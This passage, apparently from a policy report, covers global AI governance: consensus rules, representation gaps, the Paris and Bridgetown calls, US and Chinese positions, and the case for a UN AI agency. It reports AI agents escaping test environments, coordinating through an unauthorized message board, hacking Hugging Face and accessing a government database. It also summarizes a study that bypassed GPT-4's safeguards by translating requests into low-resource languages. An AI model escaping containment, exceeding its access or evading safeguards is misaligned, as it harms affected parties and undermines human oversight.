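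Under a consensus rule, France would have had to keep cutting the text until the United States and the United Kingdom could accept it, or give up on a statement. Instead it kept the wording that the other governments liked, and those two countries, which have leading AI developers, did not sign. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, both were among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration, but it relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments.

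The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, shows how seeking agreement can weaken a legal text. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations as non-members. Some European governments wanted the treaty to cover private companies in the same way as public authorities, while the United States wanted to let each country choose. The final text lets a party either apply the treaty's obligations to companies or address the risks from them by "other appropriate measures". It also excludes national defence. The United States signed in September 2024 but is not bound unless it ratifies. The Council's members could have outvoted the doubters and adopted a stricter text, but the United States, which had no vote, could then have declined to sign.

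### Consensus or a vote?

The main argument for consensus is that a text is more useful when the states that would have to comply with it have accepted it. In 1995, for example, the parties to the weapons convention agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had begun to use them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. A vote might have produced a ban sooner, but perhaps without those three states.

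Recent votes on military AI show that a General Assembly majority is weak when it lacks the relevant states. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, six of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, voted against. Very few of the 118 governments that voted in favor have a nuclear command system.

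A vote can also split governments over something they had agreed on before. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and dealt with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which all members had let through without a vote in August 2025. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural.

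Countries that lose a vote in a treaty negotiation can refuse to sign the treaty. In 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty, and the organization's head had promised that they would work by consensus. Near the end, the majority won a vote by 77 to 33 on a sentence about governments' access to networks. The United States, the United Kingdom and many others then refused to sign. Only 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so, which left two sets of rules in place.

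This evidence supports the view that leaving out powerful states does harm. It gives weaker support to the idea that consensus secures their real acceptance, since the United States let the AI panel's founding resolution pass and later turned against the panel. A government may stay silent only because it thinks a text is too unimportant to fight over. Governments can also easily comply with a declaration that requires nothing of them, so a good record of compliance with consensus texts would not prove much.

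Consensus can still produce lasting institutions when the task is modest. In July 2025 a UN working group open to all members agreed by consensus to set up a permanent forum on cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). The United States, Russia and China had disagreed about cybersecurity for years. The working group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, presented the final draft as a "finely balanced package" and urged delegates to make only surgical changes. Like the Global Dialogue on AI, the new forum is a place for discussion and gives nobody authority over governments.

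Critics of consensus have three complaints, and the Geneva talks support each of them to some degree. ABC News described the likely outcome as a deal based on a "low common denominator", which fairly describes the text that remained at 3:30 that Saturday morning. The parties were able to adopt it because they had removed the commitments that made it worthwhile.

Delay is a particular problem with AI because the technology keeps developing between sessions. The parties began talking about autonomous weapons in 2014, before the current generation of AI existed. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have since appeared in a few conflicts. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had proposed negotiations, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Diplomacy would still have been slow under majority voting, but the parties could probably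 have started on a treaty in November 2026 instead of deciding its form after another two years.

The third complaint is that one government can block a whole meeting over an unrelated issue. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the convention's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 they agreed on a shortened format, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. This left little opportunity to obstruct the meeting, but also little time to discuss weapons. When Russia blocked the agenda of the 2026 conference, it again used a procedural dispute to take time from the question delegates had come to discuss.

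This third problem seems the hardest to defend. A state can reasonably refuse a rule it will have to obey, and even a weak text may reflect what governments agree on. But a veto over who may attend a meeting or whether it may open does not protect a state from obligations it has not accepted, and only gives it something to trade.

The choice between consensus and voting is partly a choice about when to ask for a state's consent. Under consensus, governments ask for it before they adopt a text. If they adopt a treaty by vote, they still have to ask for it at ratification. Voting lets willing governments finish their work and leaves the unwilling ones outside. That can be worthwhile if the willing governments can achieve something by themselves, such as a research programme or a shared set of definitions. An AI inspectorate would achieve much less if the countries with the laboratories stayed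 outside.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may soon make this choice. Løvold concluded that they will have to pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did the same after consensus talks under the convention failed to produce one in 1996. Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they adopted a ban the next year. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but the treaty helped to stigmatize the weapons even among some states that have not joined. By December 2025, several members intended to leave the treaty as they prepared for a possible war with Russia.

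Countries can also start treaty negotiations through a vote in the General Assembly, which doesn't need everyone to agree. In December 2016 it voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. The negotiators finished the treaty in less than seven months, and by October 2025 it had 74 parties. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

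## Which countries are missing from AI governance forums?

Voting rules help only the countries that have a vote. The OECD, the G7 and the G20 have 46 member countries between them, while the UN has 193. Diplomats call forums of selected states plurilateral. These forums' AI rules can affect countries outside them, and the representation gap is the absence of those countries from the forums.

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that 118 countries were parties to none of seven prominent AI initiatives, while seven countries were parties to all of them.

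### How the Advisory Body counted

The Advisory Body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN, each of which included countries from more than one region:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports AI research (2022)
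- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul AI summit (2024)

A country counted as a party if its government had endorsed the relevant document or, for the convention, taken part in the drafting. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough, even where the union itself had joined.

Only the seven G7 members were in every initiative. Another two countries were in six initiatives, five were in five, seven in four, ten in three, 23 in two and 21 in one. In total, 75 countries took part, more than half of them in only one or two initiatives.

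The absent countries were nearly all in three of the UN's five regional groups.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others (includes the United States, Canada and Australia) | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

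The Eastern European exception was Belarus. The six African countries with any part were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

### Problems with the count

The total depends heavily on which initiatives are in the sample. The Council of Europe has 46 members, including Andorra, Monaco and San Marino, and each counted as a participant because the organization was drafting a treaty. Sixteen of the 75 countries were counted only for that reason. Without the Council of Europe, 134 countries would have been in none of the initiatives.

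The African Union took a permanent seat in the G20 in 2023. If the Advisory Body had credited that seat to every African state, the total would have fallen from 118 to 70. It had a fair reason not to, since a country that shares one seat with more than 50 others has little say in what the G20 decides. But counting only countries' own participation also leaves out work they have done within their regions. The African Union adopted an AI strategy for the continent in 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide to AI governance the same year.

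The Advisory Body also left the UN's own work out of its sample: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Every UN member could take part in negotiating the resolutions, so including them would have reduced the number of missing countries from 118 to zero. The 118 countries are therefore outside a set of plurilateral initiatives, but it would be wrong to claim they have never had a say on AI.

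The missing countries make up 61 per cent of the UN's members but only about 30 per cent of the world's population, because China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria were each in at least two initiatives. The most populous missing country was Pakistan, with about 250 million people.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that the count treats every kind of participation equally, as one point. Government lawyers spent two years negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty line by line, while a government could join the Bletchley declaration by approving a short text that the British hosts had prepared.

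The number of these initiatives a country has joined is a poor guide to its influence. China was a party to two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley declaration, the same number as Iceland, Malta and Rwanda. Argentina was a party to four, but that does not mean it has twice as much influence as China over the future of AI. The Advisory Body acknowledged that even leading AI nations were unevenly represented, but the headline number does not reflect this.

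Under any reasonable choice of plurilateral forums, Western countries would belong to most of them and African countries to few. But because of these caveats, the exact figure of 118 deserves less weight than the table above.

### What has changed since 2024

The Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date "within months", and its figure is best read as a snapshot of mid-2024. Governments have since joined, merged and founded several initiatives.

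| Initiative | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, after merging with the OECD's AI work (July 2024) | 44 | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention, first signatories (September 2024) | 9, and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 signatories | No | Yes |
| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | 86 | Yes | Yes |
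| World AI Cooperation Organization (9 November 2026) | 38 | No | Yes |
| Paris Call (23 November 2026) | 18 | Not by 10 November | Not by 10 November |

The merger increased the Global Partnership on AI's membership from 28 countries to 44, but all 44 were already among the Advisory Body's 75. They were the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. In May 2024, 46 countries supported the OECD's AI principles, again mostly OECD members.

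Any country can in principle join the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none of the first signatories came from Africa, Latin America or the Asia-Pacific group. Japan signed later, in February 2025. Once the convention is in force, a country that did not help draft it can join only by invitation, and every existing party must consent to the invitation. A single party could therefore keep out a country such as Kenya.

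The summits reached further. The 2025 Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, brought in countries such as Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand, all previously among the 118. A year later, 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Even if these included all 75 countries that the Advisory Body had found in at least one initiative, at least 11 must have come from the 118. Adding the declaration to the count would therefore leave at most 107 countries in no initiative. That would be little progress, given that the declaration required little of them.

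Many founding members of China's new organization, including Belarus, Laos and Pakistan, are among the countries missing from other AI governance forums. Its members now include some governments that Western-led forums never included.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This cannot be literally true. Of the UN's 193 members, 86 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, which leaves at most 107 possible newcomers. All 193 had also had the chance to negotiate the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. His broader point is still correct, that the Dialogue included many governments that smaller forums do not. Only about 30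 UN members missed it.

### The Paris Call

Membership counts for the newest of these initiatives, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, have quickly gone out of date. The call came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November 2026 for about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom attended by video. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next morning, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as additions. The count had reached 17 by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace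 capacity to respond* (2026), and three days later Macron put it at 18.

Two of the first nine, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, had been in none of the seven initiatives in 2024. The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta was more striking. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day after the meeting that none of the four had signed, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

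Companies also signed the Call. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among them, so it covers some of the most important American developers although the US government did not sign. They promised to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to maintain ways of shutting their models down. These promises are voluntary and no signatory can enforce them, but when the Call was signed, it had more to do with how developers behave than many declarations signed by ten times as many governments.

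Countries outside the Call would benefit from only some of its commitments. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, which anyone could use, including governments outside the Call. They also committed to share information on serious incidents and build early warning systems, but those warnings would pass between the participating governments and companies, so a government outside the Call might learn of a dangerous incident from the news.

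A second text has attracted more governments. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders of more than 20 countries backed it at the start, but France's leader did not. Global Issues reported that 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November.

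### A seat and a voice

A government can attend a forum and still have little say in it. China attended the 2023 Bletchley summit at Britain's invitation, but Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said that some sessions might not be suitable for China to join, according to Firstpost.

Small and poor countries usually have too few officials to cover the meetings. One official may handle AI, trade and telecommunications, and may be the only person in her ministry who has read the draft. At the UN's climate conferences, many working groups negotiate at the same time, so a government that sends three delegates misses most of the discussions, while large countries send hundreds and can cover everything. Travel costs are also a problem, though several UN bodies run funds that pay for delegates from the poorest countries, and the IPCC pays for experts from developing countries to attend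 its meetings.

The shortage of technical staff is worse. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited a World Bank report that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. If their governments joined an international alert system for AI incidents now, many would have nobody to act on the alerts.

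Computing power affects influence in a similar way. A government that wants to check a developer's safety claims has to run the model and test it, which takes chips and engineers. Most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States and China. Mohamed Al Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, told the Global Dialogue in July that Africa has fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres, GDN Online reported. He asked for African states to have a larger role in designing the rules. Without the means to test models, though, their delegates would have to rely on what developers and richer governments told them.

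Small countries can make up for some of this by working together. Small island states formed an alliance for the climate negotiations in 1990, and their campaign is a large part of why the 2015 Paris Agreement mentions a limit of 1.5 degrees of warming. On AI, developing countries already negotiate as a bloc of 134 in the General Assembly. A bloc spares each member from following every line of a text, but it may have to settle for positions that all 134 governments can share.

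### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

The summit in Barbados was the first high-level meeting on AI safety to make these inequalities one of its main subjects. The UN and the government of Barbados hosted it in the capital, Bridgetown. The organizers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They planned no negotiated text and excluded military AI from the agenda.

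Participants at the meeting issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. They urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing countries' ability to build and manage AI, Xinhua reported. They also wanted stronger institutions for dealing with AI risks, particularly in the Global South. They proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, so that every country would have access to a basic level of computing power. They asked for support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control.

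Most of these requests are for resources, which makes sense for governments that have found a seat of limited use without staff or chips. Meeting them would also require more from donors than from developers. The Finnish transport ministry's summary had a similar emphasis. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, it said that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with more attention to sharing its benefits evenly.

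At the summit, Guterres called for a framework on AI risk that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Three days earlier, Gill had described the same proposal much more modestly. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said, but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. If so, a country without its own inspectors would get useful guidance but would still need the money and staff that the Call to Action asked for.

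Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. When an interviewer asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of sale.

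Barbados can pass such a law without anybody's permission, but it has only about 280,000 people, so a developer that disliked the condition could stop selling there. Macron told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. The threat of losing access is credible from the EU, with about 450 million people, and would be more credible from Barbados if many other countries imposed the same condition.

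### A few countries or all of them?

Governments and experts disagree about whether the representation gap needs fixing before the rules come, or can wait until afterwards.

Those who want everyone included from the start argue partly that it is fairer. The Advisory Body also gave evidence that exclusion changes what governments discuss. Major initiatives paid little attention to subjects that matter greatly to some absent regions, including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalized groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. Some civil society groups go further and, in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, asked the Global Dialogue for an approach to AI led by the Global South.

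Safety should persuade governments that already have a seat to include others, even if fairness may not, because weaknesses that a small group overlooks can harm its own members. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University, Yong, Menghini and Bach, took harmful requests that OpenAI's GPT-4 almost always refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past the model's safeguards 79 per cent of the time. An attacker could do this with a free translation tool, without speaking any of the languages.

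Developers have improved their models since then, but the problem remains. In a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel found that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reported. Speakers of these languages are the obvious people to test for such failures, and most of them live in countries that the plurilateral forums leave out.

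Supporters of inclusion also warn that strict rules in a few countries would push risky development into the others. This is plausible in the long run, as chips spread and models become cheaper to train. For now it is mostly a prediction, because two countries host 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters, and frontier developers have few other places to move.

The same concentration is the best argument for starting with a few countries. If two countries host nearly all the leading developers, an agreement between them would do more to limit the most dangerous systems than one among the other 191. Small groups can also act quickly. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of public AI safety institutes, as B360 (2024) reported. The network first met six months later, in November, and by then its members had already tried out a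 joint test of an AI model. UN members took 17 months to appoint the experts for a scientific panel after promising to create it. The comparison slightly favors the small group, because setting up a network of existing institutes is easier than choosing 40 people whom the whole world will accept, but AI can change a lot in 17 months.

The Advisory Body accepted that it is understandable for forums to be selective early on, while governments are still experimenting, but argued that wide representation becomes more important as governance matures. This position narrows the dispute considerably, but it leaves open which few countries should go first and how the rest would join.

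The case for a small group depends on its including the countries that host the developers, and recent plurilateral efforts have done badly at this. The Paris Call began with six governments but lacked the two that matter most, so it was small without having the control over the technology that is supposed to justify a small group. Several leading companies also signed, which partly makes up for this as long as they choose to keep their commitments.

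The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for getting the remaining countries to join. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987, but they included the main producers of the chemicals it restricts. China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay to replace those chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India had both joined by 1992. Every UN member is now a party.

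International tax rules are a warning that countries left out of the drafting may later take the subject to another forum. The OECD and the G20 rewrote the rules for taxing multinational companies between 2013 and 2015. In 2016 they invited other countries to join as equals if they accepted the existing rules, and more than 100 did. In 2021, all but four of the 140 members agreed to a minimum tax on large companies, the exceptions being Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Many African governments felt they had arrived too late to shape the system, and took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In November 2023 one of its committees voted 125 to 48 to start work on a separate UN tax convention, with most OECD members voting against.

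## Is the missing mandate what stops a global AI agency?

The African governments that took international tax rules to the UN needed a majority in the General Assembly, which they had. They did not need a Secretary-General with special powers. Governments that want an AI agency could have tried the same approach at any time since Guterres first raised the idea in June 2023. They have not, which suggests that his lack of a mandate is not the main obstacle.

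Even if the UN Charter let a Secretary-General found an intergovernmental body, and Guterres founded an AI agency with 193 members, its inspectors would still need permission from the US and Chinese governments to enter developers' offices in California or Hangzhou. Neither government would have given it. The agency would also need a budget, which the General Assembly controls, and somebody would have to decide what the inspectors should look for.

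### Law

A majority of the General Assembly, 97 votes if all 193 members voted, could set up a standing forum in which governments debate AI and make recommendations. The proposal would probably get enough votes, since 117 governments voted in February 2026 to appoint the scientific panel's members over American opposition. But when the Assembly created new AI institutions in August 2025, it chose that panel, on which no state has a seat, and a yearly meeting that makes no decisions.

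China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) supports the same conclusion. Its founders were free to include inspections in their treaty but seem to have left them out.

The law still has some effect, because it requires supporters of an agency to win governments' agreement before it can exist. The Assembly accepted all 40 names Guterres proposed for the panel. A Secretary-General who could found agencies might likewise present governments with one that was already running, and its opponents would need a majority to close it. The world might then have had a modest AI agency by 2024, though not an inspectorate.

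His lack of power therefore explains who must act. To explain why they have not acted, one has to look at what governments want.

### The United States

American opposition to a new UN body predates the present administration. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, quoted a confidential paper that the United States had given to other governments at the UN. In it, the United States called any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature until governments better understood where the existing UN agencies fell short. The United States also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions.

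The United States had just led the negotiation of the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. In the paper, American officials warned against reading the resolution as a call for new UN agencies. They accepted that the UN had a unique role in building consensus but did not want it at the centre of international work on AI.

This objection was conditional, so other governments could in principle answer it by showing what the existing agencies could not do. The Biden administration also did not apply it very strictly, since five months later it accepted the Global Digital Compact, which promised both a panel and a dialogue.

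The Trump administration dropped the condition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the mildest of the three models Guterres had suggested for an AI agency.

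In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative, in which free-market economies would work as partners. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that on 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle its growth. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

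In two years the American position went from "premature" to outright rejection. But two administrations from different parties have opposed a new UN body, so a change of president might not be enough to produce one. A change could matter more outside the UN, since the Biden administration was willing to cooperate in smaller groups. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and joined a network of national safety institutes.

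### China

China has taken nearly the opposite position in public. When talks on the Compact opened in April 2024, a Chinese diplomat said the UN should be the "main channel for AI governance", Lynch reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated this to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He asked for a greater say for developing countries, criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology and called for a global governance framework with broad consensus, Xinhua reported. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasted the two powers, describing China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework.

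This support warrants caution because the diplomat who spoke in 2024 also wanted the process to be "member state-driven and based on consensus", which would let China block any inspection it disliked.

China has also given up little by supporting the UN, because American opposition means nobody is asking China to open its own laboratories. In September 2026 a group of leaders proposed exploring a body that would set and enforce standards for AI, and China did not join them. It may have had other reasons to stay away from a European initiative. But its absence is at least as informative as its speeches, because this proposal was much closer to an inspectorate than anything in WAICO's programme.

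Fu also told the Council that WAICO was the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI and invited more countries to join. This is consistent with his support for the UN. China has many allies in the General Assembly and some influence over WAICO as its host in Shanghai, and it doesn't need to choose between the two as long as neither places obligations on Chinese companies.

### Talks between the two

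Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly. Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping within days of his "globalist scheme" speech (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). By 28 September the two governments had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an arrangement on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, described as narrow.

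A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry that day whether a dialogue between two countries was closer to the American model, and whether it could be enough to govern AI globally. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He called the dialogue an "important pathway" but did not directly say whether it could be enough.

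Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

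These talks make the American objection easier to understand. Washington accepts some cooperation on safety, including discussing AI incidents with its main rival, but it objects to an institution with authority over American companies, especially one in which 192 other governments have votes. A working arrangement with China would also give it one less reason to want such an institution. China may reason similarly, though its officials would be unlikely to say so.

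### Europe and the developing countries

The governments most interested in an agency with real powers are mostly in Europe. Germany and Canada were among the first backers of the call that the leaders of Finland and Norway issued in September 2026, according to Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026). Others came from Africa, Asia and Australia, but the United States and China were missing, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

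Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. European governments have a clear interest in this because the EU already regulates advanced AI, so worldwide standards would put fewer new burdens on European companies than on their competitors.

However, the leaders asked only to explore "the creation of an international body", in the words of Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), which relayed an Al Jazeera report. That commits their governments to very little. The leaders who signed the call have the legal power to set a conference date and offer a draft treaty, but the call included neither.

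Developing countries have a majority in the Assembly and could create a forum there without European help, but their governments want different things from it. In September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil asked the Assembly for regulation of AI and large technology companies, and warned against technology without transparency. Many other governments have put computing power, training and money first. China has gained much goodwill by supporting these requests, and Guterres praised it in Shanghai for helping to advance the Assembly's first resolution on building AI capacity.

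An agency that offered training and computing power would therefore attract members easily. A government with no AI developers to inspect would be harder to persuade to join an inspectorate, although its citizens might benefit from one.

### Money

The UN was poorly placed to fund an expensive new task in 2026. At the end of January, Guterres warned member states in a letter that the organization faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July. Governments owed the regular budget $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and the United States owed most of it. Including its 2026 dues, the United States owed the regular budget about $2.2 billion in early February, and it paid about $160 million later that month.

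The UN was already shrinking. The Assembly had approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than for 2025. Guterres had proposed cutting 2,681 posts, nearly one in five of those the budget pays for.

A few days after the letter, Guterres presented his candidates for the scientific panel. At his *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African journalist, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, reminded him that the Assembly wanted the panel supported "within existing resources" and added that "there are no resources". Guterres replied that a cause of global interest would find funding. He also expected members to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. He said that "obligations are obligations" when another reporter asked why he thought the United States would pay.

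Because of the shortage, the panel works with borrowed staff. The UN's technology office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO each provide people for its secretariat, and Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates them. Any of the three that loses posts may want its people back. UNESCO will be under particular pressure because the United States, which has been paying about 8 per cent of its budget, leaves at the end of December 2026.

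Even so, the panel has kept working. It published its preliminary report in July, the month the cash was supposed to run out, and at least two shorter briefs in the autumn. An inspectorate would cost much more than forty experts who summarize research, because it would need laboratories, computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year.

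That is a large amount for the UN, which was owed about three times as much in unpaid dues at the end of 2025, but a small one for the governments that would have to agree to an AI inspectorate, and tiny compared with what companies spend on data centres. A treaty organization would also have a separate budget, paid by its own members, so the UN's arrears would not directly affect it. Lack of money can weaken a body that the Assembly has already created, as it may yet do with the panel, but it is a poor explanation for why rich countries have not founded an agency outside the UN.

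The Advisory Body's proposed fund for AI suggests that money and political will are hard to separate. In March 2024, Lynch reported, the Body's members told governments that the fund needed $10 billion to start. The next draft of the Compact, a few weeks later, proposed $100 million. Governments' ability to pay had not fallen a hundredfold in that time, so the lower figure probably reflected their unwillingness to pay more.

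### An agency to do what?

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence gave another reason for not proposing an agency. In paragraph 181 of its final report, it wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". It added that member states had not shown much appetite for "an expensive new organization".

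These are separate findings, since a government can accept the case for an agency and still not want to pay for it or obey it. The Body also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year, which ruled out almost any treaty. But its members thought states might later have to consider an agency with stronger powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

The risks do look more serious now. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in a brief that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia's prime minister then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The leaders'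 call that month, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cited AI systems that had got around safeguards in testing.

Governments are also paying more attention. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons easier to get, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

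Some of the companies an agency would oversee now want more international cooperation too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked the Council for common standards for measuring what advanced models can do, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported all three speeches.

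Companies may have their own motives, since one set of international standards is easier to comply with than dozens of national ones. Their support still weakens the idea that the industry as a whole keeps governments from acting.

Interest in an agency has grown, at least outside Washington, but the case for one is still incomplete. The events of 2026 are good evidence that developers cannot always contain their own systems, but they do not settle what an international agency should have done. An agency that collected incident reports might have warned other governments sooner. Preventing the July attack would have required the agency to have experts inside OpenAI with the authority to stop a test. Few governments have said which of these roles they want it to have, and Bengio's request shows that they have not even agreed on what counts as an incident.

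This confusion goes back to the beginning of the debate. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, pointed out that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, while Altman wanted an inspectorate like the IAEA. Two people could therefore both support "a global AI agency" and disagree about nearly everything it would do.

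### Do the existing agencies suffice?

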